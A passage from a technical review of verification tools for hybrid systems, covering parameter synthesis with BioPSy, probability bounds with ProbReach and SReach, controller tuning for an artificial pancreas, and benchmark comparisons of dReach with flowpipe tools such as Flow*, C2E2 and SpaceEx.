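Madsen and colleagues applied BioPSy to the same prostate model to find biological parameters instead of switching thresholds. They used records of a patient treated five separate times over six years, with four or five measurements per period. The two free parameters were the growth rate α_y of the resistant cells and the death rate βₓ of the sensitive ones, each between 0 and 0.05. They allowed an error of 1.4 and set both δ and the minimum box size to 0.001.

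The combined feasible set for all periods consists of two small boxes:

- α_y from 0.0225 to 0.025, with βₓ from 0.0325 to 0.0332
- α_y from 0.0211 to 0.0225, with βₓ from 0.0325 to 0.0327

Together they cover less than 0.1% of the area searched. Madsen and colleagues report a running time of 12 hours for a set of time-series data.

The set is guaranteed only for the fixed values of the other parameters. All four of Liu and colleagues' patients have α_y = 0.0242, which is inside the first range, but their values of βₓ, from 0.01 to 0.0201, are well outside both boxes. This may not be a contradiction, because the patient and the fixed parameters may differ.

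BioPSy can also check estimates from other programs, which is easier than finding a whole set of parameter values. Madsen and colleagues fitted four parameters of the prostate model with seven search methods in COPASI, a program for simulating biochemical models. Three of the seven estimates failed on all five treatment periods, and only one passed on all of them. That one has negative growth rates for both cell types and a negative death rate for the resistant cells, which makes no biological sense. The check proves that the equations fit the measurements within the allowed error, but it does not test whether the parameters are realistic.

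A guaranteed set can also show which parameters the data do not determine. For a model of cell division and ten simulated measurements, BioPSy found in ten minutes that the model fits the measurements for every value of k₄ from 175 to 185, provided that a second parameter, k₄′, is between about 0.0167 and 0.0193. The measurements therefore do not narrow k₄ down within that range. A single witness would have given one value of k₄ without showing that the others fit equally well.

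FUNMAN, a later tool, also divides parameter ranges into true and false boxes. One of its examples varies the infection rate in an epidemic model and tests whether the number of infected people stays below a threshold.

### Guaranteed sets for models with jumps

Mode switches make it harder to certify a whole box of parameter values. The solver must show that, for every value in the box, some choice of flow durations reaches the goal. To do so, it would have to refute the opposite statement, which contains a "for all" over the duration of every flow, but dReal could handle only one such quantifier per mode.

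Shmarov (2018), in *Probabilistic Bounded Reachability for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, replaces this statement with a series of simpler ones. Each describes a possible failure, in which the system gets to the stage where a certain jump or the goal should come next, but never takes the jump or reaches the goal. If none of these failures is possible for any parameter value in the box, the system reaches the goal for every value in the box.

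Shmarov's example is a cannonball that is fired at 25 metres per second and 45 degrees and keeps a fraction K of its speed when it bounces. The goal is to land at least 100 metres away after one bounce, which requires K to be at least about 0.754. The method correctly rejects the range 0.5 to 0.6 for K, accepts 0.8 to 0.9, and leaves 0.7 to 0.8 undecided.

The example also shows that the simpler statements can leave more parameter values undecided. The ball starts at ground level, so a carelessly written guard would let it bounce at launch. With K = 0.8, a ball that bounces then lands after only 41 metres. The range 0.8 to 0.9 becomes undecided, even though every value in it still has a trajectory that reaches the goal. Shmarov proves that this cannot happen if each jump is possible at only one moment in a flow.

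Shmarov implemented the method in a tool called ProbReach, which can also handle random parameters. Two of his experiments search for guaranteed sets and involve no random parameters:

- In a model of ultraviolet therapy for psoriasis, a skin disease, he simulated 65 measurements from known values of two parameters and tried to recover them. After 195 minutes, ProbReach returned 276 boxes in which every value fits the data, and the true values were among them.
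- In a model of an artificial pancreas, he searched for a constant insulin rate that brings blood glucose to within 0.5 millimoles per litre of its target in 2,000 minutes and keeps it there for another 1,000. ProbReach returned the interval from about 0.05534 to 0.05564 units per minute, and he used 0.0555 in later experiments.

### The cost of more parameters

All these searches have one or two free parameters. As in the alternans study, the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. In the BioPSy prostate example, dividing each range of 0.05 into pieces of 0.001 gives 2,500 boxes for two parameters, but about 10¹⁷ for ten. The algorithm splits only boxes it cannot decide, so it usually needs far fewer.

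Liu and colleagues list 14 parameters for the prostate model, not counting the thresholds. They treated the fitted values as exact when they searched for a schedule, although noisy data are usually compatible with many other values. A more cautious approach would be to fix a proposed pair of thresholds, let the biological parameters vary over a guaranteed set such as BioPSy's, and check whether any values in that set lead to a relapse. An unsat result would prove that the schedule works in the model for every value in the set, though a patient's tumour may not follow the model's equations.

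## Random parameters: bounding the probability of reaching an unsafe state

The searches in the last section treated every value in a parameter's range alike. Sometimes a modeller also knows how likely each value is, for example from measurements of many patients. The modeller can then ask how likely the system is to reach an unsafe state, not just whether it can. ProbReach, which Shmarov and Zuliani built on top of dReach, computes an interval guaranteed to contain this probability.

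In these models, each random parameter takes a value at the start and keeps it for the whole run. Let f be the probability density of a parameter r, and let B be the set of values for which the system reaches the unsafe set after k jumps. The probability of reaching the unsafe set this way is the integral of f over B. The user supplies f, but B depends on the differential equations and usually has no formula. ProbReach therefore works with boxes that lie entirely inside B or entirely outside it.

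### How ProbReach closes in on the probability

Shmarov and Zuliani (2014), in *ProbReach*, describe the algorithm for one random parameter. It uses the same pair of queries as the search for guaranteed parameter sets, but turns the answers into bounds on the probability. It starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the range of r into boxes and compute the probability of each box from f.
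2. Ask dReach whether any value in a box can reach the unsafe set. If the answer is unsat, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound.
3. If the answer is delta-sat, ask whether any value in the box can fail to reach the unsafe set. If this answer is unsat, add the box's probability to the lower bound.
4. If both answers are delta-sat, split the box and repeat steps 2 and 3 on each half.

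The algorithm stops when the two bounds differ by less than a chosen ε. Only unsat answers change the bounds, so the interval between them contains the true probability at every stage and the user can stop early.

ProbReach computes the probability of a box with Simpson's rule. For a box from a to b with midpoint m, the integral of f is

(b − a)/6 · (f(a) + 4f(m) + f(b)) − (b − a)⁵/2880 · f⁽⁴⁾(ξ)

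where f⁽⁴⁾ is the fourth derivative of f and ξ is an unknown point in the box. ProbReach bounds f⁽⁴⁾ over the whole box, which covers every possible ξ, much as CAPD bounds the remainder of a Taylor series. If the result is too wide, it divides the box.

Some distributions, such as the normal distribution, have unbounded ranges, but dReach requires bounded ones. ProbReach therefore cuts off the tails far enough out that their total probability is only a fraction of ε, and treats them as undecided.

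The user has to write the condition for the "can fail" query by hand. In the thermostat file printed in the 2014 paper, this condition has an "or" where it needs an "and", so every trajectory that is heating at the chosen moment counts as a failure. With that file the lower bound would stay at 0. Shmarov and Zuliani report positive lower bounds, so they must have run a different version.

### A cannonball with a random launch speed

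The cannonball from the last section is fired at 45 degrees, but it now keeps 90% of its speed when it bounces, and its launch speed v is random, with a mean of 20 metres per second and a standard deviation of 3. The unsafe set is every position at least 100 metres away, and the ball may bounce once. The first flight covers v²/g metres and the second covers 0.81 times as much, so the ball reaches 100 metres if v is at least 23.27, though ProbReach does not use this formula.

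Suppose it starts with the speeds from 11 to 29, three standard deviations on each side of the mean, and divides them into four boxes:

| Launch speed | Probability | Can a ball reach 100 m? | Can a ball fail to? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | 0.4987 | unsat | not needed | upper bound falls to 0.5013 |
| 20 to 23 | 0.3413 | unsat | not needed | upper bound falls to 0.1600 |
| 23 to 26 | 0.1359 | delta-sat | delta-sat | split |
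| 26 to 29 | 0.0214 | delta-sat | unsat | lower bound rises to 0.0214 |

The probability is therefore between 0.0214 and 0.1600. The gap is the probability of the undecided box plus that of the tails, which is 0.0027. For the undecided box, the first part of Simpson's formula gives 0.13567, and the remainder adds between 0.00009 and 0.00026.

ProbReach now splits this box at 24.5. Every speed in the upper half is enough to reach 100 metres, so the lower bound rises to 0.0655. After three more rounds of splitting, the only undecided box runs from about 23.19 to 23.38, and the probability is between 0.1289 and 0.1454. The true probability is about 0.1379.

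In the 2014 paper, ProbReach narrowed this down to an interval of width 10⁻⁹ in 192 seconds, or 29 seconds with the parallel version on 24 cores. (The paper gives the variance of the launch speed as 1, but its results for zero, one, two and three bounces all match a standard deviation of 3.)

### When the interval stops shrinking

Shmarov and Zuliani state that, for continuous random parameters, ProbReach can make the probability interval narrower than any chosen ε. In their proof, δ decreases as the boxes shrink, because with a fixed δ a thin strip of values around the threshold could stay undecided however small the boxes become. The published algorithm splits boxes without lowering δ, so a very small ε also requires the user to choose a very small δ.

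Even with this adjustment, the claim is too strong. If the random parameter has no effect on the system, the probability is either 0 or 1, and an interval narrower than 1 can contain only one of these values. If the claim were true, ProbReach could therefore decide exact bounded reachability, which no algorithm can do in general.

The method can fail for a thermostat that always heats to exactly 22 degrees. If the unsafe set is x ≥ 22, dReach may return delta-sat for both queries on every box, however small δ is, and the interval stays at [0, 1]. The guarantee also requires that such borderline parameter values have probability zero. The cannonball example meets this condition, since 23.27 is the only borderline speed.

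In *ProbReach*, a short summary of their work, Shmarov and Zuliani (2015) acknowledge that the guarantee fails if all the random parameters are discrete. If one value has probability 0.3 and dReach can't decide whether it leads to an unsafe state, ProbReach can't split that value, so the probability interval stays at least 0.3 wide.

Nondeterministic parameters, which have a range but no probabilities, are a more common obstacle. In another version of the cannonball model, the launch angle is random, but the starting position can be anywhere from −5 to 5 metres and g anywhere from 9.8 to 9.81. For one bounce, ProbReach returned the interval from 0.0647 to 0.1294, although ε was 0.001. Almost all of this width comes from the nondeterministic parameters. The range formula gives a probability of about 0.0648 for the least favourable position and gravity, and 0.1292 for the most favourable. Both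 values are possible, so more computation could barely narrow the interval.

The interval can also be wider than the true range of probabilities. Suppose half of all balls are fast, and a switch in an unknown position determines whether the fast or the slow ones reach the unsafe set. The probability of reaching it is 0.5 in either position. But every speed reaches the unsafe set in one position and misses it in the other, so the "can reach" and "can fail" queries both return delta-sat for every box of speeds, and the bounds stay at 0 and 1. *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of ProbReach that computes separate intervals for different boxes of nondeterministic values, which would solve the problem here.

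Nondeterminism can also add a lot of computation. In the prostate cancer model with a random growth rate for the resistant cells, ProbReach took 12 minutes to show that the probability of a relapse within 100 days is between 0.4738 and 0.4744. When the growth rate of the sensitive cells could also vary over a small range, the run took 25 hours and the interval was three times as wide. A smaller limit on the box size may explain part of the extra time.

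### A car collision and an insulin pump

Shmarov and Zuliani also tested ProbReach on a driving scenario. Two cars travel in the same lane at 11.12 metres per second, or about 40 kilometres per hour. The rear car overtakes at up to 16.67 metres per second, returns to the lane once it is 22.24 metres ahead, and brakes to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. The other driver reacts after one second and brakes at a random rate with a mean of 1.35 and a variance of 0.01. ProbReach computed a collision probability between 0.5064 and 0.5072 in 1,869 seconds of CPU time.

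This result can be checked by hand. The overtaking car needs 34.7 metres to stop, so the other car can travel 57.0 metres before hitting it. The other car covers 11.1 metres during the reaction time and must stop within the remaining 45.9, which requires braking at 1.348 or more. The probability of weaker braking, and so of a collision, is about 0.493. The published interval contains 0.507, the probability of stronger braking, so the reported figure is probably the chance that the cars do not collide, unless the model file differs from the description.

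Shmarov and Zuliani write that all their simulation results cover ProbReach's intervals, but in this case the simulation gave an interval of 0.4966 to 0.5066, which overlaps ProbReach's interval without fully covering it.

ProbReach is much slower when the differential equations are hard to enclose. The 2014 tool paper includes a model of blood glucose with eight variables and one random starting value. ProbReach proved that the probability of glucose returning to normal within an hour of the insulin pump starting is between 0.999657 and 0.999712. This took 40 days of computing time, or just under six days on 24 cores. A less precise run, with ε = 0.01, still took 32 days.

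As in parameter synthesis, the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. With n random parameters, ProbReach splits an undecided box into 2ⁿ smaller ones.

### Sampling the parameters with SReach

SReach, which ran dReach on sampled parameter values in the second alternans study, avoids this growth. It repeatedly draws new values for all the random parameters until a statistical test's stopping condition is met, and estimates the probability from the share of delta-sat answers (Wang, Zuliani and colleagues, *SReach*, 2014). In the experiments, the estimate had to be within 0.01 of the true probability with 99% confidence. The number of samples this requires does not depend on the number of parameters. SReach also allows jumps with random outcomes, which it converts into extra random parameters.

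Wang and colleagues made six parameters of a prostate cancer model random to represent differences between patients. They then estimated how likely three pairs of treatment thresholds were to prevent a relapse:

| Thresholds (r₀, r₁) | Delta-sat samples | Estimate | CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 | 8,226 of 16,584 | 0.496 | 2.7 hours |
| 7, 11 | 335 of 336 | 0.994 | 5.1 hours |
| 10, 15 | 240 of 240 | 0.996 | 33.8 hours |

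The treatment succeeded in all 240 samples. The estimate is 0.996 rather than 1 because SReach's formula adds one success and one failure to the count, which gives 241/242.

SReach's unsat answers are correct, but a delta-sat answer can be a false alarm, and SReach counts it as a success. SReach therefore does not always decide correctly whether the system reaches the unsafe region for a given sample, although Wang and colleagues say it does. As in the search for treatment thresholds, counting false alarms as successes could make a treatment look better than it is.

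Sampling also can't prove that something is impossible. In a model of bacteria killed by a light-activated protein, none of 240 samples followed a certain path. Wang and colleagues made the path more likely, again found a probability near zero, and concluded that the model can never enter one of its modes. This is reasonable evidence, but 240 samples would miss an event with a 1% probability about 9% of the time.

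For rare events, ProbReach's guaranteed method can be faster than simulation. Shmarov and Zuliani compared it with ordinary simulation on a thermostat model in which the probability is about 9.4 × 10⁻⁸. ProbReach took 268 seconds to compute an interval of width 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Simulation took 33,015 seconds for 230 billion runs, and its confidence interval was from 0 to 5.1 × 10⁻⁶. The comparison is somewhat unfair to simulation, because the formula for the confidence interval does not depend on how rare the event is. The simulated estimate was almost exactly at the lower end of ProbReach's interval.

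The 2021 survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* classifies ProbReach as a statistical model checking tool. ProbReach's original algorithm involves no sampling, so this label fits only a statistical option added later, which samples the random parameters.

### Choosing the settings of an insulin controller

A controller's settings are nondeterministic parameters that the designer can choose. Shmarov and colleagues used ProbReach to choose them for a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a type that is widespread in industry. If e(t) is the difference between the target and the measured value, the control input is

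u(t) = K_p·e(t) + K_i·∫₀ᵗ e(s) ds + K_d·de/dt

The three constants, called gains, define the controller completely. The aim is to find gains that minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Shmarov and colleagues assumed that the controller acts continuously, because a digital controller would add a jump at every time step and make the unrolled formula impractically long.

Shmarov and colleagues applied the method to an artificial pancreas, a device that measures the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes and controls an insulin pump. The model covers a day with three meals about five hours apart. The meals vary randomly in size, with averages of 40, 90 and 60 grams of carbohydrate. A state is unsafe if the glucose level is outside the range from 4 to 16 millimoles per litre. They set the upper limit above 10, the typical healthy maximum, because a temporary rise after meals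 is unavoidable.

ProbReach's statistical option was used to search for the gains, but it does not guarantee finding the best ones. The safest controller it found took about 26 hours of CPU time to find. With 99% confidence, the probability of leaving the range during the day under this controller is between 0.196 and 0.246. With a constant insulin rate and no PID controller, the probability is at least 0.97.

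Three other controllers also had to keep the accumulated error below certain limits, and the reported probabilities count exceeding these limits as reaching a bad state. With the strictest limits, the probability was again at least 0.97, but mainly because the controller never met them. In 1,000 simulated days, glucose left the allowed range on 17 to 22% of days with each of the four PID controllers. These violations were brief, and glucose never fell below 4.

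The formal guarantee is much narrower. Shmarov and colleagues fixed the gains and used ProbReach's original, non-statistical method to find the largest first meal after which glucose stays in range for 12 hours. This was 88 grams for the safest controller, compared with 69 grams for the constant insulin rate. The guarantee took about an hour to compute and covers every meal size from 0 to 88 grams, but it applies only to a single meal, a steady starting state, and a model in which the controller always has exact glucose readings.

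The 88-gram maximum is a cautious estimate that may be below the true limit, and it applies only to a first meal. The result therefore does not show that the second meal, at 90 grams on average, exceeds the allowed maximum, although Shmarov and colleagues say they have formally proved this.

*Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to digital controllers with noisy measurements. Such a controller computes each control input from the last L control inputs, the current error and the last L errors, so it has 2L + 1 parameters. The method uses fast, ordinary simulation to find candidate values for these parameters, then a validated solver to compute a confidence interval for the probability that the resulting controller is safe. If this probability is too low, the method increases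 L and searches again.

Separating the search from the check matters even more for a neural network, which has far too many weights for a box-by-box search. After training, the weights are constants, like the gains in the 12-hour proof, so the solver does not have to search over them. It still has to handle a much longer formula for the controller.

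## Engines, quadcopters and standard benchmarks: dReach compared with flowpipe tools

dReach searches for a single trajectory that ends in the unsafe set. Most other tools for hybrid systems compute a flowpipe, a chain of sets that together contain all states reachable over a time span, and then check whether it touches the unsafe set. Which approach works better depends on the model, and the difference can be between seconds and no answer at all.

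### One trajectory or all of them

Schupp, Ábrahám and colleagues describe the usual way to build a flowpipe in *Current Challenges in the Verification of Hybrid Systems*. The tool divides time into short segments and for each one computes a set containing every state the system can be in during that segment. Where a set overlaps the guard of a jump, the tool applies the reset to the overlap and starts a new flowpipe in the next mode. It has to do this for every jump any of the states could take, so a model with many possible mode sequences can need a very large number of flowpipes.

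Gao and colleagues argue that dReach avoids this overhead because it searches for one counterexample and never stores the full set of reachable states. A SAT solver also handles the choice of modes well. The advantage is greatest when an unsafe trajectory exists. To prove safety, dReach still has to rule out every mode sequence within the bound.

If a flowpipe misses the unsafe set, the system is safe, but if the two overlap, the overlap may contain only states that the approximation added. Schupp and colleagues conclude that flowpipe methods can prove safety but not unsafety, whereas solvers can in theory prove both. dReach proves unsafety only for the weakened model, but its witness gives an engineer a concrete trajectory to simulate and inspect, which an overlap does not.

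### How Flow* encloses a flow

Flow* is a flowpipe tool for nonlinear systems that represents its sets as Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus a small interval, the remainder, that covers the error. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe the steps for JuliaReach, a newer tool that also uses Taylor models:

1. Compute a Taylor polynomial in time whose coefficients are themselves polynomials in the starting values, ignoring errors for now.
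2. Choose an interval for the remainder.
3. Substitute the polynomial plus remainder into the integral form of the differential equation. If the new remainder lies inside the chosen one, the enclosure is valid. Otherwise, enlarge the remainder or shorten the time step.
4. Evaluate the result over all starting values.

For the earlier equation dx/dt = −x, with x starting in [1, 2] and a step of 0.1, the tool writes the starting value as a = 1.5 + 0.5s, with s between −1 and 1. The second-order polynomial is a(1 − t + t²/2). If the tool tries the remainder J = [−0.0004, 0.0001], substituting the polynomial plus J for x in a − ∫x gives the same polynomial with a new remainder of −at³/6 − tJ, which lies within [−0.00035, 0.00004]. This is inside J, so the enclosure is valid. At t = 0.1, the polynomial is 0.905a, and the state lies in [0.9046, 1.8101]. The exact range is about [0.9048, 1.8097].

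Plain interval arithmetic gave the wider range [0.8, 1.9] for a first-order version of this step. The polynomial gives a narrower range because it uses the same variable s for every occurrence of the starting value. The next step starts from 0.905a plus the small remainder, so the tool still tracks which end state belongs to which starting state. This also limits the wrapping effect.

Jumps are harder for Flow*, because it must intersect its curved sets with the guard. Schupp and colleagues, who include three developers of Flow*, tried it on a platoon of three automated vehicles following a human driver. The model has one mode for working communication and one for disrupted communication. Flow* computed clearly larger sets than SpaceEx, which is designed for linear dynamics. This was partly because Flow* followed all paths with up to five jumps, while SpaceEx stopped after computing five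 jumps in total. Flow* also lost precision at each jump, and the errors accumulated.

### How C2E2 widens simulations

C2E2 builds its enclosure from simulations. Fan, Qi and colleagues, in *Automatic reachability analysis for nonlinear hybrid models with C2E2*, describe the procedure:

1. Cover the starting set with small balls and simulate the system from the centre of each.
2. Widen each simulation into a tube that contains every trajectory from its ball.
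3. Compare the tube with the unsafe set.
4. If the comparison is inconclusive, cover the ball with smaller ones and repeat.

The width of the tube comes from a discrepancy function, which bounds how far apart two trajectories can be after a given time. C2E2 users originally had to supply this function, but the later version computes it from the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of the rates. The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric matrix (J + Jᵀ)/2 limits how fast two trajectories can separate. For each short time span, C2E2 computes an upper bound b on this eigenvalue that holds throughout a rough enclosure of the states. It then multiplies the distance at the start of the span by e^(bt), where t is the time elapsed since then.

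For dx/dt = −x, b is −1. A simulation from 1.5 reaches 1.3573 after 0.1 time units, and the starting radius of 0.5 shrinks to 0.4524. The tube therefore ends at [0.9048, 1.8097], which is the exact range to four decimal places.

C2E2 can also prove that a system is unsafe. If the tube lies entirely inside the unsafe set at some moment, so do all the trajectories it contains. This result is stronger than delta-sat because it applies to the exact model. But the guarantee depends on whether the user chooses CAPD as the simulator, which bounds its own errors, or an ordinary solver from the Boost library, which does not.

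### A quadcopter and an electronic oscillator

Gao and colleagues tested dReach on a quadcopter model with 17 differential equations per mode. They include the three positions, three speeds, three angles and three rotation rates, and the equations for the angles are long fractions of sines and cosines. The electronic oscillator has six variables, and its rates also contain products of sines and cosines. With δ = 0.01, the results were:

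| Model | Modes | Jumps | Variables in formula | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 1 | 89 | delta-sat | 2.4 s |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 125 | delta-sat | 5.0 s |
| Quadcopter | 4 | 3 | 161 | delta-sat | 13.8 s |
| Quadcopter | 4 | 3 | 161 | unsat | 2.8 s |
| Oscillator | 3 | 2 | 48 | delta-sat | 3.1 s |
| Oscillator | 3 | 11 | 174 | unsat | 1.0 s |

With three jumps, the quadcopter's unsat run was almost five times as fast as its delta-sat run. The oscillator's unsat run was also faster than its delta-sat run, even though the unsat formula had 11 jumps and the delta-sat formula had two. A contradiction near the start or end of a trajectory can empty the boxes before the solver has integrated every flow, whereas finding a witness requires an enclosure for each flow. The unsat times may therefore reflect how easy the questions were more than how large the models were.

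The paper says that those questions concern control problems but does not give the starting states or goals. It also has a sign error in the equation for vertical speed. When the quadcopter is level, the equation makes rotor thrust point the same way as gravity, so a quadcopter that followed it could never hover. As with the bouncing ball, the model file may be correct.

These runs show that dReal can integrate a 17-variable model with trigonometric functions in seconds. Gao and colleagues write that dReach solves models "beyond the scope of other existing tools", but they report no runs of other tools on the quadcopter or the oscillator.

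### Three variables that defeat dReach

In the same paper, Gao and colleagues give an example on which dReach fails. If u, v and w stand for x − 2, y + 2 and z − 1, the equations are:

du/dt = −9u − 7v + w + 0.2uv + 0.1uw + 0.1vw + 0.5w²

dv/dt = 6u + 4v + w

dw/dt = 3u + 2v − 2.5w

Flow* quickly computes a tight enclosure of this system, but dReach does not finish in a reasonable time because, according to Gao and colleagues, CAPD's enclosure "blows up". The system looks much easier than the quadcopter, since it has only three variables and no term more complicated than a product of two of them.

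The equations also look harmless, because all the rates are zero at u = v = w = 0 and trajectories that start nearby spiral into that point. The eigenvalues of the linear part are about −5.7 and −0.9 ± 1.5i, so a small set of starting states eventually shrinks by a factor of about e^(−0.9) per time unit.

The system is hard to enclose in boxes because large terms with opposite signs, such as −7v in the first equation and 6u in the second, almost cancel. A method that replaced the set with an upright box at every moment would lose this cancellation, and its box could grow by a factor of about 1,200 per time unit, according to a calculation that uses only the linear part. CAPD's tilted shapes should prevent most of this growth, so the calculation only partly explains the difficulty.

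C2E2's basic bound has a similar weakness. At the resting point, the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 is about 4.3, so the bound would let the tube widen by a factor of more than 70 per time unit, although the trajectories converge. In *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge*, Duggirala, Fan and colleagues handle such cases by changing coordinates first. In suitable coordinates, the rate for this example becomes the correct −0.9. Each change multiplies the bound by a constant factor, so the tool cannot change coordinates too often.

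Gao and colleagues reply that the failure lies in CAPD, not in their method, and that any tool for computing reachable sets could replace it. This is right in principle, because the pruning operators need only an enclosure that contains all solutions and narrows as the boxes shrink, and Flow* could supply one. The replacement would help most within a single long flow, as in this example. Between flows, dReal would still keep only a box and lose the polynomial that linked end states to starting states. To keep the polynomial, dReal would have to store Taylor models instead of intervals.

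### The air–fuel ratio of a car engine

A petrol engine needs a nearly constant ratio of air to fuel to limit emissions and run efficiently. Toyota's powertrain benchmark is a series of increasingly realistic models of the controller for this ratio. Duggirala and colleagues used C2E2 on a version with polynomial differential equations. They describe their work as the first verification of any model in the series.

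The model has four modes: startup, normal, power and sensor failure. Its main variables are the air–fuel ratio, the pressure in the intake manifold, the controller's estimate of that pressure, and an integrator that corrects lasting errors. The ratio should stay close to 14.7, or 12.5 in power mode. The results include:

| Requirement on the ratio | Answer | Simulations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
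| Within 20% in all modes | proved | 53 | 11 min 58 s |
| Within 5% in normal mode | proved | 50 | 10 min 28 s |
| Within 2% in startup mode | violated | 2 | 24 s |
| Within 10% in power mode | violated | 4 | 43 s |
| Within 5%, from 1 time unit after a switch to power mode | proved | 53 | 11 min 35 s |
| Within 5%, from 0.5 time units after the switch | violated | 4 | 45 s |

C2E2 found a violation in less than a minute because it stops at the first tube that violates a requirement, whereas a proof needed tubes that covered the whole starting set. The last two rows also show that the controller needs more than half a time unit, but no more than one, to settle after the switch.

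The proofs cover a ball of starting states that represents measurement error, but only two sets of driver behaviour. C2E2 cannot leave the driver's actions unspecified, so Duggirala and colleagues fixed the pattern of throttle changes in advance. dReach's formulas are less restrictive because they treat the duration of each flow as a variable, so the solver can search over all switching times at once.

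Flow* could not verify this model, and Duggirala and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's complicated dynamics. Fan and colleagues also report that C2E2 took less than 10 seconds on a ten-variable heart model that took Flow* 500 seconds. Flow*'s success on the three-variable system therefore does not make it the best choice for nonlinear models in general. Neither paper includes a dReach run.

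C2E2 could not handle the most complex model in the series because the model contains time delays and lookup tables. Roohi, Wang and colleagues instead simulated the program code generated from that model (*Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark*, 2017). Their statistical result covers at least 98% of the possible initial operating conditions. Like SReach's estimates, it is based on samples and is not a proof for every starting state.

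### dReach and flowpipe tools on the same models

Kundu, Sarkar and Ray (2025), in *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems*, provide a direct comparison. They ran dReach with its default δ of 0.001 against several flowpipe tools, with limits of 20 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. All the models consist of several connected automata with linear or constant rates. The table shows some of the times in seconds, including those of their own tool, SAT-Reach-C:

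| Model | Combined modes | SpaceEx | dReach | SAT-Reach-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moving objects, unsafe | 81 | 73.5 | 22.9 | 0.5 |
| Two moving objects, safe | 81 | 9.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Three moving objects, safe | 729 | over time | 67.3 | 0.7 |
| Three moving objects, unsafe | 729 | over time | out of memory | 1.3 |
| Oscillator with 16 filters, unsafe | 4 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 1.2 |
| Reactor with six control rods, safe | 5,103 | 0.07 | 367 | 2.2 |

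The moving objects cross a grid of cells, each with its own equations of motion, so they can take many routes. dReach did better than SpaceEx here, as expected from its search strategy. On the filtered oscillator, which has only four modes but 18 variables, there was little for the SAT solver to do, and SpaceEx was about 50 times faster. The reactor has thousands of modes, but SpaceEx creates only those that the system reaches, so it finished almost at once.

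dReach ran out of memory on many of the larger models. It needs all the automata combined into one, and the three moving objects together have 5,103 possible jumps at every step. With a bound of nine jumps, that makes about 46,000 options. The modular encoding by Bae and Gao avoids combining the automata, but it is not part of dReach and the comparison did not include it.

These results do not show which tool is better for the nonlinear models dReach was designed for, because the differential equations tested are all linear. The tools also give different guarantees. According to Schupp and colleagues, SpaceEx uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its "safe" verdicts are not formally guaranteed against rounding errors, while dReach's are.

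SAT-Reach-C combines the two strategies by refinement. A SAT solver first proposes a sequence of modes that would lead to the unsafe set if the differential equations were ignored. The tool then computes a flowpipe along this sequence only. If the flowpipe never meets the guard of the next jump, the sequence is impossible, and the tool excludes it and every longer sequence that begins the same way. It also stores flowpipes for reuse. On one model with 390,625 combined modes, this cut the time from 3,054 seconds to 662.

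This is close to what Gao and colleagues had proposed, with a SAT solver for the modes and a flowpipe tool for the flows. Its main disadvantage is that its unsafe results are less informative than dReach's. When a flowpipe overlaps the unsafe set, SAT-Reach-C stops and its algorithm returns "unknown". Kundu and colleagues count this as "unsafe" in their experiments, although the overlap could be a false alarm caused by an error of unknown size. A delta-sat answer from dReach can also be a false alarm, but it limits the error in each condition to δ.

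### Recent competition results

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for hybrid-system tools. Five tools took part in its nonlinear category in 2025: Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex, JuliaReach and the theorem prover KeYmaera X. dReach and Flow* did not take part that year, nor in 2022 (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2022, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*) or 2024 (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*).

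The 2025 results still help to show which models are hard. These are times in seconds for the four tools that compute reachable sets:

| Problem | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction, least stiff | 110 | 138 | 522 | 69 |
| Chemical reaction, most stiff | 612 | 321 | 6,287 | 3,810 |
| Enzymes, starting values ±0.01 | 35 | 9.1 | 12 | 5.5 |
| Enzymes, starting values ±0.1 | 305 | 242 | 1,942 | 5.1 |
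| Two coupled oscillators | no result | 526 | 990 | 1.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | no result | 35 | 147 | 110 |
| Car in traffic | no result | 150 | 357 | 168 |

A system is stiff if some of its variables change much faster than others, which forces a solver to take tiny steps. The chemical reaction benchmark starts from a single point, so the size of the starting set doesn't contribute to its difficulty. JuliaReach needed 5,895 steps for the mildest version and 71,117 for the stiffest. CORA, which adjusts its settings as it runs, performed best on the stiffest version. Stiffness would cause a second problem for dReach, because running fast-decaying equations in reverse makes backward pruning almost useless.

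Taylor models have an advantage when the starting set is large. In the seven-variable enzyme model, making the starting ranges ten times larger barely changed JuliaReach's time, although its users also chose a much looser error tolerance for the larger set. DynIbex had to split the larger set into 64 pieces. On the coupled oscillators, CORA split the starting set into 13 pieces, DynIbex needed 363 simulations, and Ariadne would have needed too many pieces to finish. DynIbex is the most similar of the four to dReal because it combines interval constraints with validated integration. Its times suggest that dReal would also struggle with large starting sets, though DynIbex uses more flexible shapes than boxes.

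The docking problem is difficult because the spacecraft may abort its approach at any moment between 120 and 150 minutes, so the jump can start from a long stretch of the flowpipe. Ariadne could not merge the resulting sets and had to track too many of them. In dReach's formula, the jump time would be just one more variable with an interval of possible values.

In the traffic problem, a controller steers a car along a planned path despite disturbances and measurement errors. JuliaReach succeeded only for constant disturbances, because it cannot handle ones that vary over time. KeYmaera X succeeded in 27 seconds, but proved only that the steering and acceleration commands stay within their limits, not that the car avoids a collision.

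### Whether dReach is still maintained

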